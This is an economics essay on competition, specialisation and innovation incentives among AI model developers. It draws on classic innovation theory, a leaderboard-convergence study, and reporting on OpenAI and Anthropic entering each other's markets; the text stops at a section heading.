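But the monopoly's profits also helped pay for Bell Labs, as Corrigan acknowledges, and without them AT&T might have demanded quicker commercial results. The case is better evidence that a monopolist will delay using inventions than that it will stop inventing.

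Corrigan's AI example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that surprised American companies with a cheaper way to build capable models. He says the American companies had all been following the same expensive approach. Yet they were competing hard with one another at the time, and DeepSeek economised partly because American export controls restricted its access to chips. The episode shows the value of developers trying different methods, which they may not do even when they compete closely. Specialisation could help if work in different fields led developers to different methods.

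Corrigan wants a varied industry and easy entry as well as competition, and he accepts that too much competition can reduce innovation. He also accepts that large companies have the money, data and computing power that frontier models require, but he argues that protecting these companies would remove the pressure on them to use those resources well. They could also keep newcomers out through their control of cloud computing, app stores and office software, so a company might hold a lead without having the best model.

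Aghion has taken a similar position on AI. In September 2026 he said AI could add more than a percentage point to annual productivity growth over the next decade, but that the gains could be smaller if governments failed to curb market concentration, according to Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026).

### When a lead would weaken the incentive to invest

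The argument that a large lead weakens investment holds only if the lead would last without further spending, buyers find it hard to leave, and improvements mostly replace the leader's own sales instead of enlarging the market.

A lead in general capability is unlikely to last by itself. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to increases in the computing power used for training, and only modestly to methods that a single developer keeps to itself. A leader would therefore have to keep buying computing power to stay ahead. Followers also need less and less computing power to reach older levels of performance. The amount needed for some modest levels fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied.

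The OECD has tracked which developers offer the best combinations of quality and price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically kept its place for only a few months. A leader that stopped improving would soon face better alternatives, and its margin would shrink.

Exclusive access to computing power could make a lead last longer. So could the experience that Sutskever expects developers to accumulate in particular fields, which overall measures of capability would not detect. A developer might have to keep spending on R&D to stay ahead in general ability, but be able to spend less on AI for litigation if its lead there were secure.

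Buyers face some costs in switching providers, but these are easy to overstate. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested moving a long conversation from one provider to another. Providers store a processed copy of a conversation and charge much less for text they have already processed. With a history of 200,000 tokens, the first request to the new provider, which used a Qwen model, cost about 26 times as much as another request to the old one, DeepSeek. But the new provider charged 44% less than DeepSeek would have charged to process the whole history again. The high price of moving came from losing the stored copy, which a customer starting a new conversation would not have.

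Other obstacles to switching last longer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points to personal histories that don't transfer easily and to the work of reconnecting a model to a company's other software. It cites an estimate that moving more work to open-weight models would be worth about $25 billion a year, which suggests that many buyers stay with expensive models despite the potential savings. Some may just be paying for reliability. The startup Lindy, by contrast, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

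*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could do much of the work of switching providers, and predicts that lock-in will last mainly where customers can't export the history that makes a service useful to them. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), experience with one developer's model also gives a business a reason to stay with that developer's later models. A law firm that had spent years adapting a model to its cases would be harder to win over than someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays.

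A developer whose buyers can't leave still has some reason to innovate. Shapiro divides the gain from an innovation into the extra margin on existing sales, the old margin on extra sales, and the extra margin on those extra sales. Suppose a developer has 100 customers and earns 10 from each, and a better model would let it earn 11. If buyers moved freely, the model would also attract 20 more customers, for a gain of 100 + 200 + 20 = 320. If habit and switching costs limited the new customers to two, the gain would be 100 + 20 + 2 = 122. But saving 1 on the cost of serving each existing customer would be worth 100 in either case. A developer with captive customers could therefore neglect the quality of its model and still work hard to run it cheaply.

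The remaining assumption, that improvements mostly replace the leader's own sales, fits the 2026 market poorly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues both grew by nearly half in the third quarter, which they could not have done just by taking customers from each other. Better agents brought in work that customers had not previously given to any model.

Some improvements replace existing sales instead of adding to them. A better chatbot brings in no extra revenue from a subscriber on the same monthly fee, unless it keeps that person from leaving. If a developer passes on a cost saving by cutting its price per task by 40%, its customers must run two-thirds more tasks before its revenue recovers. A developer with no rivals could keep the saving, but one with rivals might lose customers if it tried.

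A developer with a better model can win many of its new customers from rivals. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) represents the market as three developers with 27% of customers each, and the remaining 19% choose something else. If one developer's better model attracts people from each alternative in proportion to that alternative's share, 74% of its new customers come from the other two developers and 26% from outside. If each developer served a separate niche, it could win only the customers from outside.

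All three assumptions are more plausible for a niche than for the market as a whole. A developer that dominated AI for litigation could have experience that rivals lacked and customers who had built their work around its model. Its incentive to keep improving the model would then depend largely on whether better and cheaper legal work brought in clients who now do without a lawyer.

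## The case that profits and size, not close rivalry, sustain R&D

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that firms develop new products because they hope to earn monopoly profits from them, at least for a while. If rivals immediately drove every price down to cost, firms would have no such hope. He therefore rejected perfect competition as an ideal, and thought an economy that always made the best use of its resources could fall behind one that never did.

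Schumpeter also believed that large firms were better at research and better able to pay for it. But as Shapiro notes, he did not admire entrenched monopolies. Mookherjee and Ray point out that competition was central to his idea of "creative destruction", in which new products ruin established firms. On this view, a specialised developer's high margins could be useful, as long as another developer with a better model could take them away.

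### Where the money comes from

Schumpeter's point about paying for research is now somewhat weaker. Shapiro observes that small firms can now raise money from outside investors, including venture capital funds. OpenAI pays for its research while making large losses.

Investors still have to expect profits eventually. Many companies were entering the market in 2024 despite its low margins, and Korinek and Vipra inferred that these companies expected large rewards later. Narayanan and Kapur calculate the revenue needed to recover the $4–8 trillion projected to be invested in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. If companies must recover it within five years from a net margin of 5%, annual revenue would have to reach $16–32 trillion, and the upper figure is a quarter of the world's present yearly output. With a margin of 25%, revenue of $3.2–6.4 trillion would be enough. Much of this infrastructure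 will serve customers instead of supporting research, but the same investors pay for both.

### How copying reduces the reward

The modern form of Schumpeter's argument is that nobody will pay for research if others can copy the result at once. The earlier Cournot example, in which an invention cut the cost of serving each unit from 2 to 1.90, shows the effect. Arrow's inventor earned 0.30 by licensing the invention to competing firms. A developer that keeps it for its own use saves money only on its own sales:

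| Who has the invention | Inventor's gain |
|---|---|
| A monopolist | 0.15 |
| One of three competing firms | 0.12 |
| All three firms, because two copy the inventor at once | 0.04 |

The monopolist now gains the most, which reverses Arrow's result. In the last case the two copiers gain as much as the inventor without paying for any research, so each firm would rather wait for another to do it. Gilbert (2006) surveys the theory in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and similarly concludes that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when inventors have exclusive rights and weakens it when they do not, though there are exceptions in both cases.

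One exception is when copying is expensive. If two firms with the same invention would compete away all the profit, a second firm has no reason to spend money developing it, so the first has the market to itself without needing a patent. The latecomer in Sutskever's argument stayed out of the litigation market for the same reason. Copying harms research most when it is cheap and still leaves the copier some profit.

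In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj consider how well AI developers can prevent rivals from copying their work. Patents offer little protection, because the main methods are public and much AI research is too abstract to patent. But developers can keep their models' parameters, training data and fine-tuning methods secret. Training also involves a lot of craft knowledge, which engineers acquire through trial and error and can't easily write down. Azoulay and colleagues cautiously conclude that the leading developers can protect much of what they know, although engineers who change jobs will gradually spread it.

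### Assets that rivals lack

A developer can profit from an invention even after its rivals understand it, if those rivals lack something else needed to sell it. Economists call these other necessities complementary assets. Azoulay and colleagues list six for AI: computing power for training, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from users that improves the model. They expect control of these assets to leave a few large firms in charge of general models, with newcomers mostly building applications on top of them.

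They see the leak of Meta's Llama model as a natural experiment. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the model's parameters online. Within a month, outsiders had adapted it in several ways, and by the end of the year 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is consistent with complementary assets being important, but Llama was also well behind the frontier when it leaked, and a leak of the best model available would have been a much harder test.

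Azoulay and colleagues argue that progress in AI does not strictly require many competitors, and that forcing leading firms to share their technology could weaken their incentive to improve it. But they also fear that powerful model developers would discourage innovation by companies that build applications, and they want governments to make computing power and other assets easier to share.

Complementary assets also give a developer some income that doesn't depend on innovation. When computing power is scarce, a company that has it could rent it out or use it to serve customers with an ageing model. Schumpeter's argument depends on profits that a firm would lose if it stopped innovating, and these assets can protect a firm from that loss.

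### When an incumbent has more to lose

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an incumbent can have a stronger reason to innovate than a newcomer. In the earlier example of Arrow's argument, a better model could raise a secure incumbent's profit from 10 to 16, and a newcomer with that model would earn 7. Suppose the newcomer's success would also cut the incumbent's profit to 4.

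If the newcomer will develop the model unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent must compare 16 with 4, rather than with 10. Being first is now worth 12 to the incumbent, twice its gain when it was secure, but only 7 to the newcomer. Arrow and his critics therefore agree on the arithmetic but make different assumptions about whether the incumbent faces a threat.

The efficiency effect arises because one firm that owns both models earns more than two competing firms earn together. Here the sole owner earns 16, while the competitors earn 4 and 7, for a total of 11. The incumbent's gain therefore exceeds the newcomer's by the difference, 5.

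In Gilbert and Newbery's model, whoever spends the most on research is certain to win the patent, as in an auction. The newcomer would spend up to 7, so the incumbent spends slightly more and wins. It keeps about 9 after paying for the research, which is less than the 10 it earned before the threat but much better than the 4 it would earn if the newcomer won. The incumbent outspent the newcomer, as anyone who favours large, profitable firms can point out, but without the newcomer it would have refused to do even the research costing 6.50 in the earlier example.

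The result also depends on the incumbent being alone in its market. Gilbert cites a 1985 analysis in which John Vickers found that a newcomer may outbid any one of several incumbents for a small cost reduction. The same is true in the Cournot example. Suppose a newcomer will enter if it obtains the invention that cuts the serving cost to 1.90. A monopolist would pay up to 1.47 to get the invention first, more than the 1.14 it is worth to the newcomer. With three incumbents, each would pay at most 0.34, while the newcomer would pay up to 0.46. Each incumbent would bear only a third of the damage from entry, so none has enough reason to prevent it alone.

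The efficiency effect may therefore be weak in a general market that three developers share and stronger in a niche that one developer has to itself. Specialisation could increase a developer's incentive to innovate in this way, but only if others could plausibly enter its niche.

Salant (1982) raised another difficulty in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*. The winner of a patent can sell it. The incumbent would pay up to 12 for exclusive rights to the better model, so a newcomer could hope to earn more than 7 by inventing it. The patent might then be worth as much to the newcomer as to the incumbent, and the more efficient researcher would win it. An AI startup that expects a large developer to buy it is in a similar position.

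### Uncertain success

Research spending improves the chance of a discovery but doesn't guarantee one. When Jennifer Reinganum accounted for this uncertainty in 1983, she found that the incumbent would spend less than the newcomer. An incumbent keeps earning its present profit until somebody succeeds, so it is in less of a hurry than a newcomer that earns nothing. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) replied to Gilbert and Newbery that the incumbent would win the patent less than half the time because it spent less.

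This reply works best for what economists call a drastic innovation, one so much better than the old product that the old product no longer limits its price. Suppose the owner of a drastically better model earns 16, whoever it is, and the other firm earns nothing. If p is the chance that the newcomer would succeed in the incumbent's absence, then success is worth

6 + 6p to the incumbent for an ordinary improvement, and 6 + 10p for a drastic one.

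| Chance that the newcomer would otherwise succeed | Ordinary improvement: incumbent's gain | Ordinary improvement: newcomer's gain | Drastic innovation: incumbent's gain | Drastic innovation: newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| 100% | 12 | 7 | 16 | 16 |

The top row is Arrow's case and the bottom row is Gilbert and Newbery's. The incumbent has more to gain than the newcomer from an ordinary improvement once the threat is greater than one in six, but never from a drastic innovation. These calculations leave out the timing of discoveries, but they are consistent with Gilbert's survey. It reports plausible examples of uncertain races over ordinary improvements in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the newcomer.

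A slightly better chatbot is an ordinary improvement, because customers can keep using the old one if the new one is too expensive. An agent that does work no earlier model could do is closer to a drastic innovation. Leading developers may therefore have more incentive than challengers to refine existing products, and less incentive to attempt something new.

In Reinganum's model, past research doesn't help a firm make the next discovery, so nobody can build up a lead. When experience does help, a firm can get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) describes earlier models without uncertainty in which a tiny advantage lets the leader keep its rival out while behaving like a monopolist. Gilbert compares such a leader to a boat that stays ahead in a sailing race by blocking the others' wind, without putting up more sail.

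When success is uncertain, experience can have the opposite effect. In simulations Ulrich Doraszelski published in 2003, a leader may rely on what it already knows and cut its spending, while a follower works harder to catch up. If each further year of experience helps less than the one before, the follower always spends more. The accumulated learning that Sutskever expects could therefore either discourage rivals from entering a field or give them a chance to catch up while the leader cuts spending, depending on how quickly the value of extra experience declines.

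### When research budgets escalate

In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), the economist John Sutton examined why heavy research spending leads to a few large firms in some industries but leaves room for many in others. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by leaving the market. Technology fixes some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory, while others, such as R&D and advertising, depend on how much firms choose to spend. According to a review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), Sutton had argued earlier that the second kind is especially likely to produce concentrated industries. If the entry cost is fixed, a growing market has room for more firms. But firms that compete through research may respond to growth by raising their budgets until the market has room for only the same few.

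Whether this happens depends partly on how widely research results apply. Suppose four specialised developers serve programming, writing, law and medicine, and each makes a profit of 5 a year. One of them considers a research programme that costs 6 and would let it take half the profit in any field where the research improves its model. If the same research improves the model in every field, the developer would gain 7.50 from the other three, so the programme is worthwhile. The others must then match its spending or lose half their profits. If each field needs its own research, spending 6 would gain the developer only 2.50 from one competitor, and the four specialists can coexist.

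If the market doubled, shared research would bring in 15 and could justify a much larger budget. Research for a single new field would bring in 5, still less than its cost. Sutton's account also requires buyers to be willing to switch. Companies that make general models could not win over a lawyer who would never use one, however much they spent on research.

Pre-training resembles the shared research in this example because it improves a model for nearly every use. This resemblance suggests a market with rising budgets and few firms, as does the threefold annual growth in spending on computing. But newcomers with enough money can still enter such a market. Korinek and Vipra cite xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months.

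Post-training and experience on the job look more like separate research for each field, and would leave room for specialists. That could change if general models became good enough. If better pre-training made experience of litigation unnecessary, for example, law would no longer be a separate field for research, and its specialist would have to compete to develop general models.

Sutton's work also weakens one of Schumpeter's arguments. Schumpeter observed that much technical progress came from large firms. But if a technology rewards ever larger research budgets, it will produce both large firms and a lot of research, and the firms' size need not be what causes the research. Gilbert adds that Sutton's theory sets only a minimum level of concentration. That minimum may be quite low, so the theory doesn't show that an industry needs to be as concentrated as it is.

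### Margins and the reward for a more capable model

Close competition can also reduce what a developer earns from making its model more capable. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) analyse a developer that chooses how capable to make its model when greater capability requires more electricity. They mainly study whether AI will run on renewable energy, but they also consider competing developers. Competition lowers profit margins, which makes developers more sensitive to energy costs, but developers still build frontier models if the market is valuable enough.

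A simplified calculation shows why the size of the market matters. Let capability x run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the frontier. Suppose the developer earns m for each unit of capability and its energy cost is x², so that each further step costs more than the last. Then

profit = mx − x²,

which is greatest at x = m ÷ 2, or at the frontier if m is 2 or more. If competition cuts m from 2 to 1, the developer stops halfway to the frontier. If competition cuts m from 4 to 2, it still goes all the way.

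Given how fast developers' revenues were growing, the market of late 2026 looks more like the case where m starts at 4. Competition might do more harm to research if growth slowed and training costs kept rising. Gui and Dai's main model also covers only one period, so it leaves out the future profits a developer might win by getting ahead of its rivals now.

### What both sides can accept

Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, and proposes three principles that draw on both. The first is contestability, described earlier as the test of how many profitable sales a firm would win or protect with a better product. It covers both Arrow's secure monopolist, which has few sales to win and none to protect, and Gilbert and Newbery's threatened monopolist, which has a lot to protect.

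Appropriability is the share of an innovation's benefits that the innovator keeps. In the Cournot example, a monopolist passes on half of any small cost saving to its customers and keeps about two-thirds of the total benefit. Rapid copying reduces this share. Shapiro thinks many economists who seem to show that competition harms innovation have really shown that copying does. A developer could still profit from its own success while strong rivals try to build better models, provided they can't reproduce that success immediately.

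However, copying isn't always the reason a developer profits little from an improvement. If three developers are each about to release a similar coding agent, the first to release it only makes it available slightly sooner. Customers would have received most of the benefit anyway, so the first developer's small profit doesn't show that society is paying too little for research.

Shapiro's remaining principle, synergies, concerns the ability to innovate. A firm may need to combine several assets to succeed, such as a promising research method and enough computing power to test it. Size can help, but firms can sometimes combine these assets through a contract or joint venture instead of a merger.

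Specialisation would probably raise appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps, because rivals would find it harder to copy years of experience in a field. It would also lower contestability, the ability of rivals to win customers by innovating, if that experience kept them out altogether. Those who think profits sustain R&D and those who think competition does can both accept this trade-off but disagree about which effect is larger.

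Shapiro applies the principles to the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission decided in 2004 not to challenge the merger, partly because economists had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro would have presumed that it harmed innovation unless the companies could show that it let them do better research or keep more of the benefit from it. The two companies were rivals in R&D before either had a treatment to sell. Two AI developers with entirely different customers could likewise be the only ones pursuing a particular advance, and a merger between them could weaken research even if buyers kept all their current choices.

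## Whether specialisation lasts

Specialisation can soften competition or protect profits only while it lasts. If rivals can match a specialist within a year, its buyers will soon have alternatives again. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen of Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, studies what keeps developers different. It models developers competing to beat one another in comparisons, then examines two and a half years of scores.

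### When two developers stay in their own fields

In their game, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities. The more it invests in a capability, the higher its score there, and the more often people prefer its model for that kind of request. Each developer wants the largest possible value of

payoff = average win rate − cost of investment.

The win rate stands for doing better than rivals in general. The game doesn't require developers to care about any particular leaderboard.

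Suppose developers A and B compete in coding and writing, which count equally. If A invests x in coding, its coding score is ln(1 + x), so each further unit adds less than the one before. A is a quarter as productive in writing, where the same investment gives a score of ¼ ln(1 + x). B's productivity in the two areas is reversed. For either developer, a unit of investment is worthwhile only if it raises the win rate by at least 1/18, or about 5.6 percentage points.

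If each developer invests 1 in its own field and nothing in the other, it scores ln 2, about 0.69, in its own field and zero in its rival's. A developer that is ahead by d wins a comparison with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), so A wins two-thirds of coding comparisons, a third of writing comparisons and half overall.

To see whether A would change its plan, consider a slightly higher score in either field. At these odds, it raises the win rate in that field by ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9 of the increase, and the overall win rate by half of that, 1/9. Another small investment in coding raises A's score at a rate of ½, so

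gain from more coding = 1/9 × ½ = 1/18, and gain from entering writing = 1/9 × ¼ = 1/36.

The gain from investing in coding equals its cost, so A has no reason to invest more or less there. The gain from investing in writing is only half its cost, so A doesn't invest in it. A larger investment wouldn't help, because returns diminish. Investing a full unit in writing would raise A's overall win rate from 50% to about 52%, at a cost of 5.6 points. B doesn't invest in coding for the same reason.

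A would enter writing if its productivity there were above one-half. The table shows where the two developers settle as they become better at each other's fields. Similarity is 1 when they have the same relative strengths and 0 when there is no field in which both score above zero.

| Productivity in the rival's field | Investment in own field | Investment in rival's field | Win rate in own field | Similarity |
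|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 60% | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the developers have identical methods and build identical models. Raman, Fang and Chen prove that nearly identical methods also lead to nearly identical models, as long as a small change in one developer's methods doesn't cause large changes in how everyone invests. Developers specialise only if each has a comparative advantage, meaning that, relative to its rival, it is better at improving some capabilities than others.

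Investment in a developer's own field also rises from 1.00 to 1.25 down the table, although its productivity there stays the same. This is because a small improvement decides more comparisons when scores are close. The increase resembles the escape-competition effect but is modest here.

A larger market could also end specialisation by making winning more valuable. A and B would each invest more in their own field, with diminishing returns, until the next unit would achieve more in the rival's field, even for a developer only a quarter as productive there. In this example that happens once each has invested 3 units in its own field, which they would do if winning were worth about 2.8 times as much. Rapid growth like Anthropic's and OpenAI's in 2026 could push specialists into each other's fields unless the cost of improving models rose just as fast.

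Different methods don't guarantee different models either. In another of the researchers' examples, one capability counts for 65% of the result and the other for 35%. Two developers can each make two kinds of investment, and the kind that works well for one developer works badly for the other. They invest in entirely different ways but end up with almost the same relative strengths, because both are pursuing the capability that counts for more. In a market, these weights correspond to what buyers will pay for each kind of work. If programming pays far better than anything else, developers may all concentrate on programming, whatever they are best at.

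The researchers also consider investment that accumulates over many periods. If a developer that is behind in a capability always has enough room to improve, every gap shrinks towards zero, and specialisation disappears along with the leader's advantage. That condition is hard to meet, and gaps can last indefinitely if developers' methods remain different or one developer keeps investing much more than the others.

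### What the leaderboard scores show

The scores come from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two answers. They cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman, Fang and Chen used the eight categories available for the whole period: coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, conversations with several turns, and English.

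They took each developer's best model and removed the effect of its overall strength and of the general level of scores in each category. For example, a developer that is 50 points above average overall but 70 above average in coding has a relative strength of 20 points in coding.

On average, two developers' strengths were about as similar as chance would produce. The average similarity was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when the researchers shuffled scores among developers at random. But some groups of developers are alike. Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and weaker in coding and maths. OpenAI and Anthropic are grouped together, with models that are relatively strong at following instructions and handling longer queries, and relatively weak in English. The two companies built their businesses on different customers, but their models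 don't have very different strengths on this leaderboard.

Some relative strengths and weaknesses last. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter, and the other 75 changed sides at least once. Anthropic was always relatively weak in English, for example, and the Canadian developer Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. If a coin toss had decided each quarter's result, one would expect fewer than one of the 104 to stay on the same side throughout. That comparison overstates the evidence for lasting specialisation, because a developer's best model can keep its place for several months, so the quarters aren't independent.

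The overall size of these relative strengths grew at first and then shrank. This was true both of the full set of developers and of the 14 present throughout, so newcomers with similar models don't explain the decline.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. The researchers examined 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. When the old model was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, the new one typically improved by an extra 4.8 points there. This extra improvement was 4.6 points for 2025 releases and 8.5 points for 2026 releases.

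Chance could produce some of this pattern, because if a model scored low through bad luck, a successor with average luck would look like an improvement. The researchers corrected for this, and a separate check on part of the data suggested that chance alone would produce only about one point.

However, their calculation compares each developer with its own usual position in a category. A developer that normally trails the leader by 30 points, falls 50 behind and then returns to 30 would count as catching up, even though it never got closer than usual. The same data can therefore contain both strong catch-up and lasting differences.

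The catch-up may also have little to do with rivals. Once the researchers accounted for a developer's own previous score, a stronger rival did not predict a bigger improvement. Developers may have fixed their worst weaknesses because those were the easiest to fix.

Overall scores moved much closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points behind wins about 36% of comparisons with the leader.

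Usage spread out as well. The researchers matched the scores with data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can send requests to many developers' models. They measured the effective number of developers, which gives less weight to those with small shares:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares).

The effective number of developers on OpenRouter, a count that reflects how evenly usage is divided among them, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as only 1.9. About 70% of tokens went to strong models, meaning those within 150 points of the leader.

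This spread fits either view of specialisation. Customers might be choosing a different specialist for each task, or dividing their work among interchangeable models by price. OpenRouter handles only a small share of AI use, and it sometimes selects the model automatically.

This evidence does not show that competition on leaderboards caused models to change, and Raman, Fang and Chen do not claim that it did. Competition and model development influence each other, and the data cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also warn that models with different scores may not give users different results.

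The eight categories are also not markets. "Longer queries" is not a product, and a single request for programming help can fall into several categories if it is long, written in English and part of an extended conversation. Law and accountancy are not among the categories, so a developer could become far better than its rivals at litigation without affecting these results. The scores also come from comparing answers, which is a limited guide to how well an agent does a day's work. They are good evidence that the leading models have become closer in general ability, but much weaker evidence about specialisation in particular jobs.

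### How training makes models alike or different

Sutskever blamed shared pre-training data for the similarity of models. In the game's terms, this shared data makes developers' methods alike, but different later training could give each developer a comparative advantage.

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever explained why developers have more choice in later training than in pre-training. They have little to decide in pre-training because they want all the data they can get. For reinforcement learning, they must choose which tasks the model will practise, and Sutskever had heard that every company had teams inventing new ones. Judging by what people were posting online, he thought companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

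Relative strengths in the LM Arena scores shrank in the later part of the period, and catching up was strongest in 2026. If later training mainly made models different, its growth should have pushed them further apart instead.

Sutskever himself described a practice that could explain the shrinkage. Developers want good test scores when they release a model, so they take inspiration from public tests when choosing practice tasks. If they all consult the same tests, later training will make their models more alike in whatever those tests measure. The models could still be becoming less alike in work that no public test covers, such as handling a particular bank's paperwork.

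How long specialisation lasts also depends on how far practice in one field helps in another. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and still does very well. He and Patel expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought current models were more like the first, because they are trained on enormous numbers of problems of one kind and gain less general ability from it than a person would.

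Poor transfer of this kind favours specialists. A developer that has paid for extensive practice in one field keeps its advantage until a rival pays for similar practice, and the rival's experience in other fields does little to reduce that cost. But Sutskever predicted separate niches for a future system that learns as well as people do. Such a system would need less practice to enter a new field, so the advance that created the specialists would also make it easier for rivals to catch up with them. His prediction would then depend on fields where even a fast learner needs a lot of experience that newcomers can't easily get.

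### Entry into rivals' fields

The contest over coding agents is the best-documented case of a frontier developer entering a field where another was ahead. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). By March 2026, the company's executives were instead completing plans to concentrate on coding and business users, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026).

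Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees they could not afford to be "distracted by side quests" and called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. The gains came largely from Claude Code and Claude Cowork. OpenAI later shut down its video generation and began preparing a single application for business and coding, as the journalist Alex Kantrowitz noted in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

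Dropping projects made OpenAI more specialised, but also more like Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had pursued far fewer products and had stayed out of audio, image and video generation. When two developers concentrate on what pays best, they can compete more closely than when one was pursuing many projects. This is the outcome of the game in which one capability matters much more than the other.

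OpenAI had started to catch up before it announced the change, so Anthropic's early success in coding agents did not keep a well-funded rival out for long. The investment-research company Sacra estimates in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026. This estimate is rough, and user numbers don't show how much work people gave each agent, but Axios also judged in April that Codex had rapidly closed the gap.

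The two companies have since competed for the same corporate budgets. Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for customers that had used up their purchased tokens, which gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

Other companies have made similar moves. The Information's *Three Charts Show How xAI, Meta and Anthropic Are Entering Each Other's Turf* (2026) describes Meta launching an AI agent for businesses, xAI renting out spare computing capacity and Anthropic moving to develop its own chips. Only Meta's agent competes directly with what Anthropic and OpenAI sell to customers. The other two moves concern the supply of computing power, so they provide little evidence about whether models are becoming more alike.

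Developers have also entered the markets of companies that build on their models. Claude Code and Codex compete with Cursor, a coding tool that uses Anthropic's models, as Business Insider reported in *AI Companies Are Rapidly Expanding Into Each Other's Markets* (2026). Codex has since become a general assistant that can answer emails, manage files and schedule meetings. Anthropic has also entered design.

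Some of these ventures may not last. Michiel Kotting, an investor interviewed for the article, co-founded the shopping site Shopping.com and feared the worst when Google launched a direct competitor, Froogle. But Google was earning so much from its main business that it never pursued Froogle seriously. Another investor, Tom Sheridan, expected AI developers to stop entering fields where they were "good-but-not-best" once they had to answer to public shareholders. His firm had backed Lovable, a startup threatened by such entry, so it stood to benefit if he was right. But OpenAI's retreat from video shows that developers do sometimes abandon fields they have entered.

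The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) interpreted OpenAI's many side projects, including a browser and a social video app, as a search for something more durable than a commodity model. On that reading, OpenAI was trying to differentiate itself from its rivals but had not yet found a lasting way to do so.

There is also evidence that the companies remain different in how they make money. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (McCarthy and Sokol, 2026) describes three strategies that were all working in March 2026. ChatGPT had about 79% of the market and earned a moderate amount per user. Gemini had 12% and almost no direct revenue, because Google funded it from its other businesses. Claude had under 1% but earned 40 times as much per user as Gemini, although almost any paid product would compare well with one that earns so little. In November, *Le jour où OpenAI et Anthropic ont divergé* (Krim,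 2026) still described the strategies as diverging, and compared OpenAI with Facebook and Anthropic with Apple.

These contrasts are mostly in customers and pricing rather than in what the models do best, and they can change quickly. Within eight months of McCarthy and Sokol's analysis, most of OpenAI's revenue was coming from business customers. A company can keep a huge free consumer service and still compete directly with Anthropic for the customers who pay the most.

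Anthropic concentrates on programming but was also drawn to law, the field Sutskever chose as an example. Shares of RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised software and information services, fell sharply after Anthropic announced its move into applications. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes the fall as an overreaction, because most law firms won't write their own critical software and will still want an outside supplier to check and monitor it. The head of Emergent, a startup that helps people without programming skills build apps, made a similar point to Business Insider, saying that coding was only 20–30% of the work and that making an application secure and reliable was harder.

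If they are right, specialisation may last longer among the companies that adapt models to a profession than among the models' developers. A law firm could depend on one supplier for software adapted to its cases, while that supplier could choose among several similar frontier models. The niche would then protect the supplier's profits, but frontier developers would still have to compete for the supplier's business.

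## Whether buyers treat the models as substitutes

Developers with different strengths still compete if their buyers would switch when a price or a model's quality changed. Two programmers who both prefer Claude to GPT might differ in how large a rise in Claude's price would make them switch. Models' test scores don't measure this difference, so economists look at what buyers do.

### How economists measure substitution

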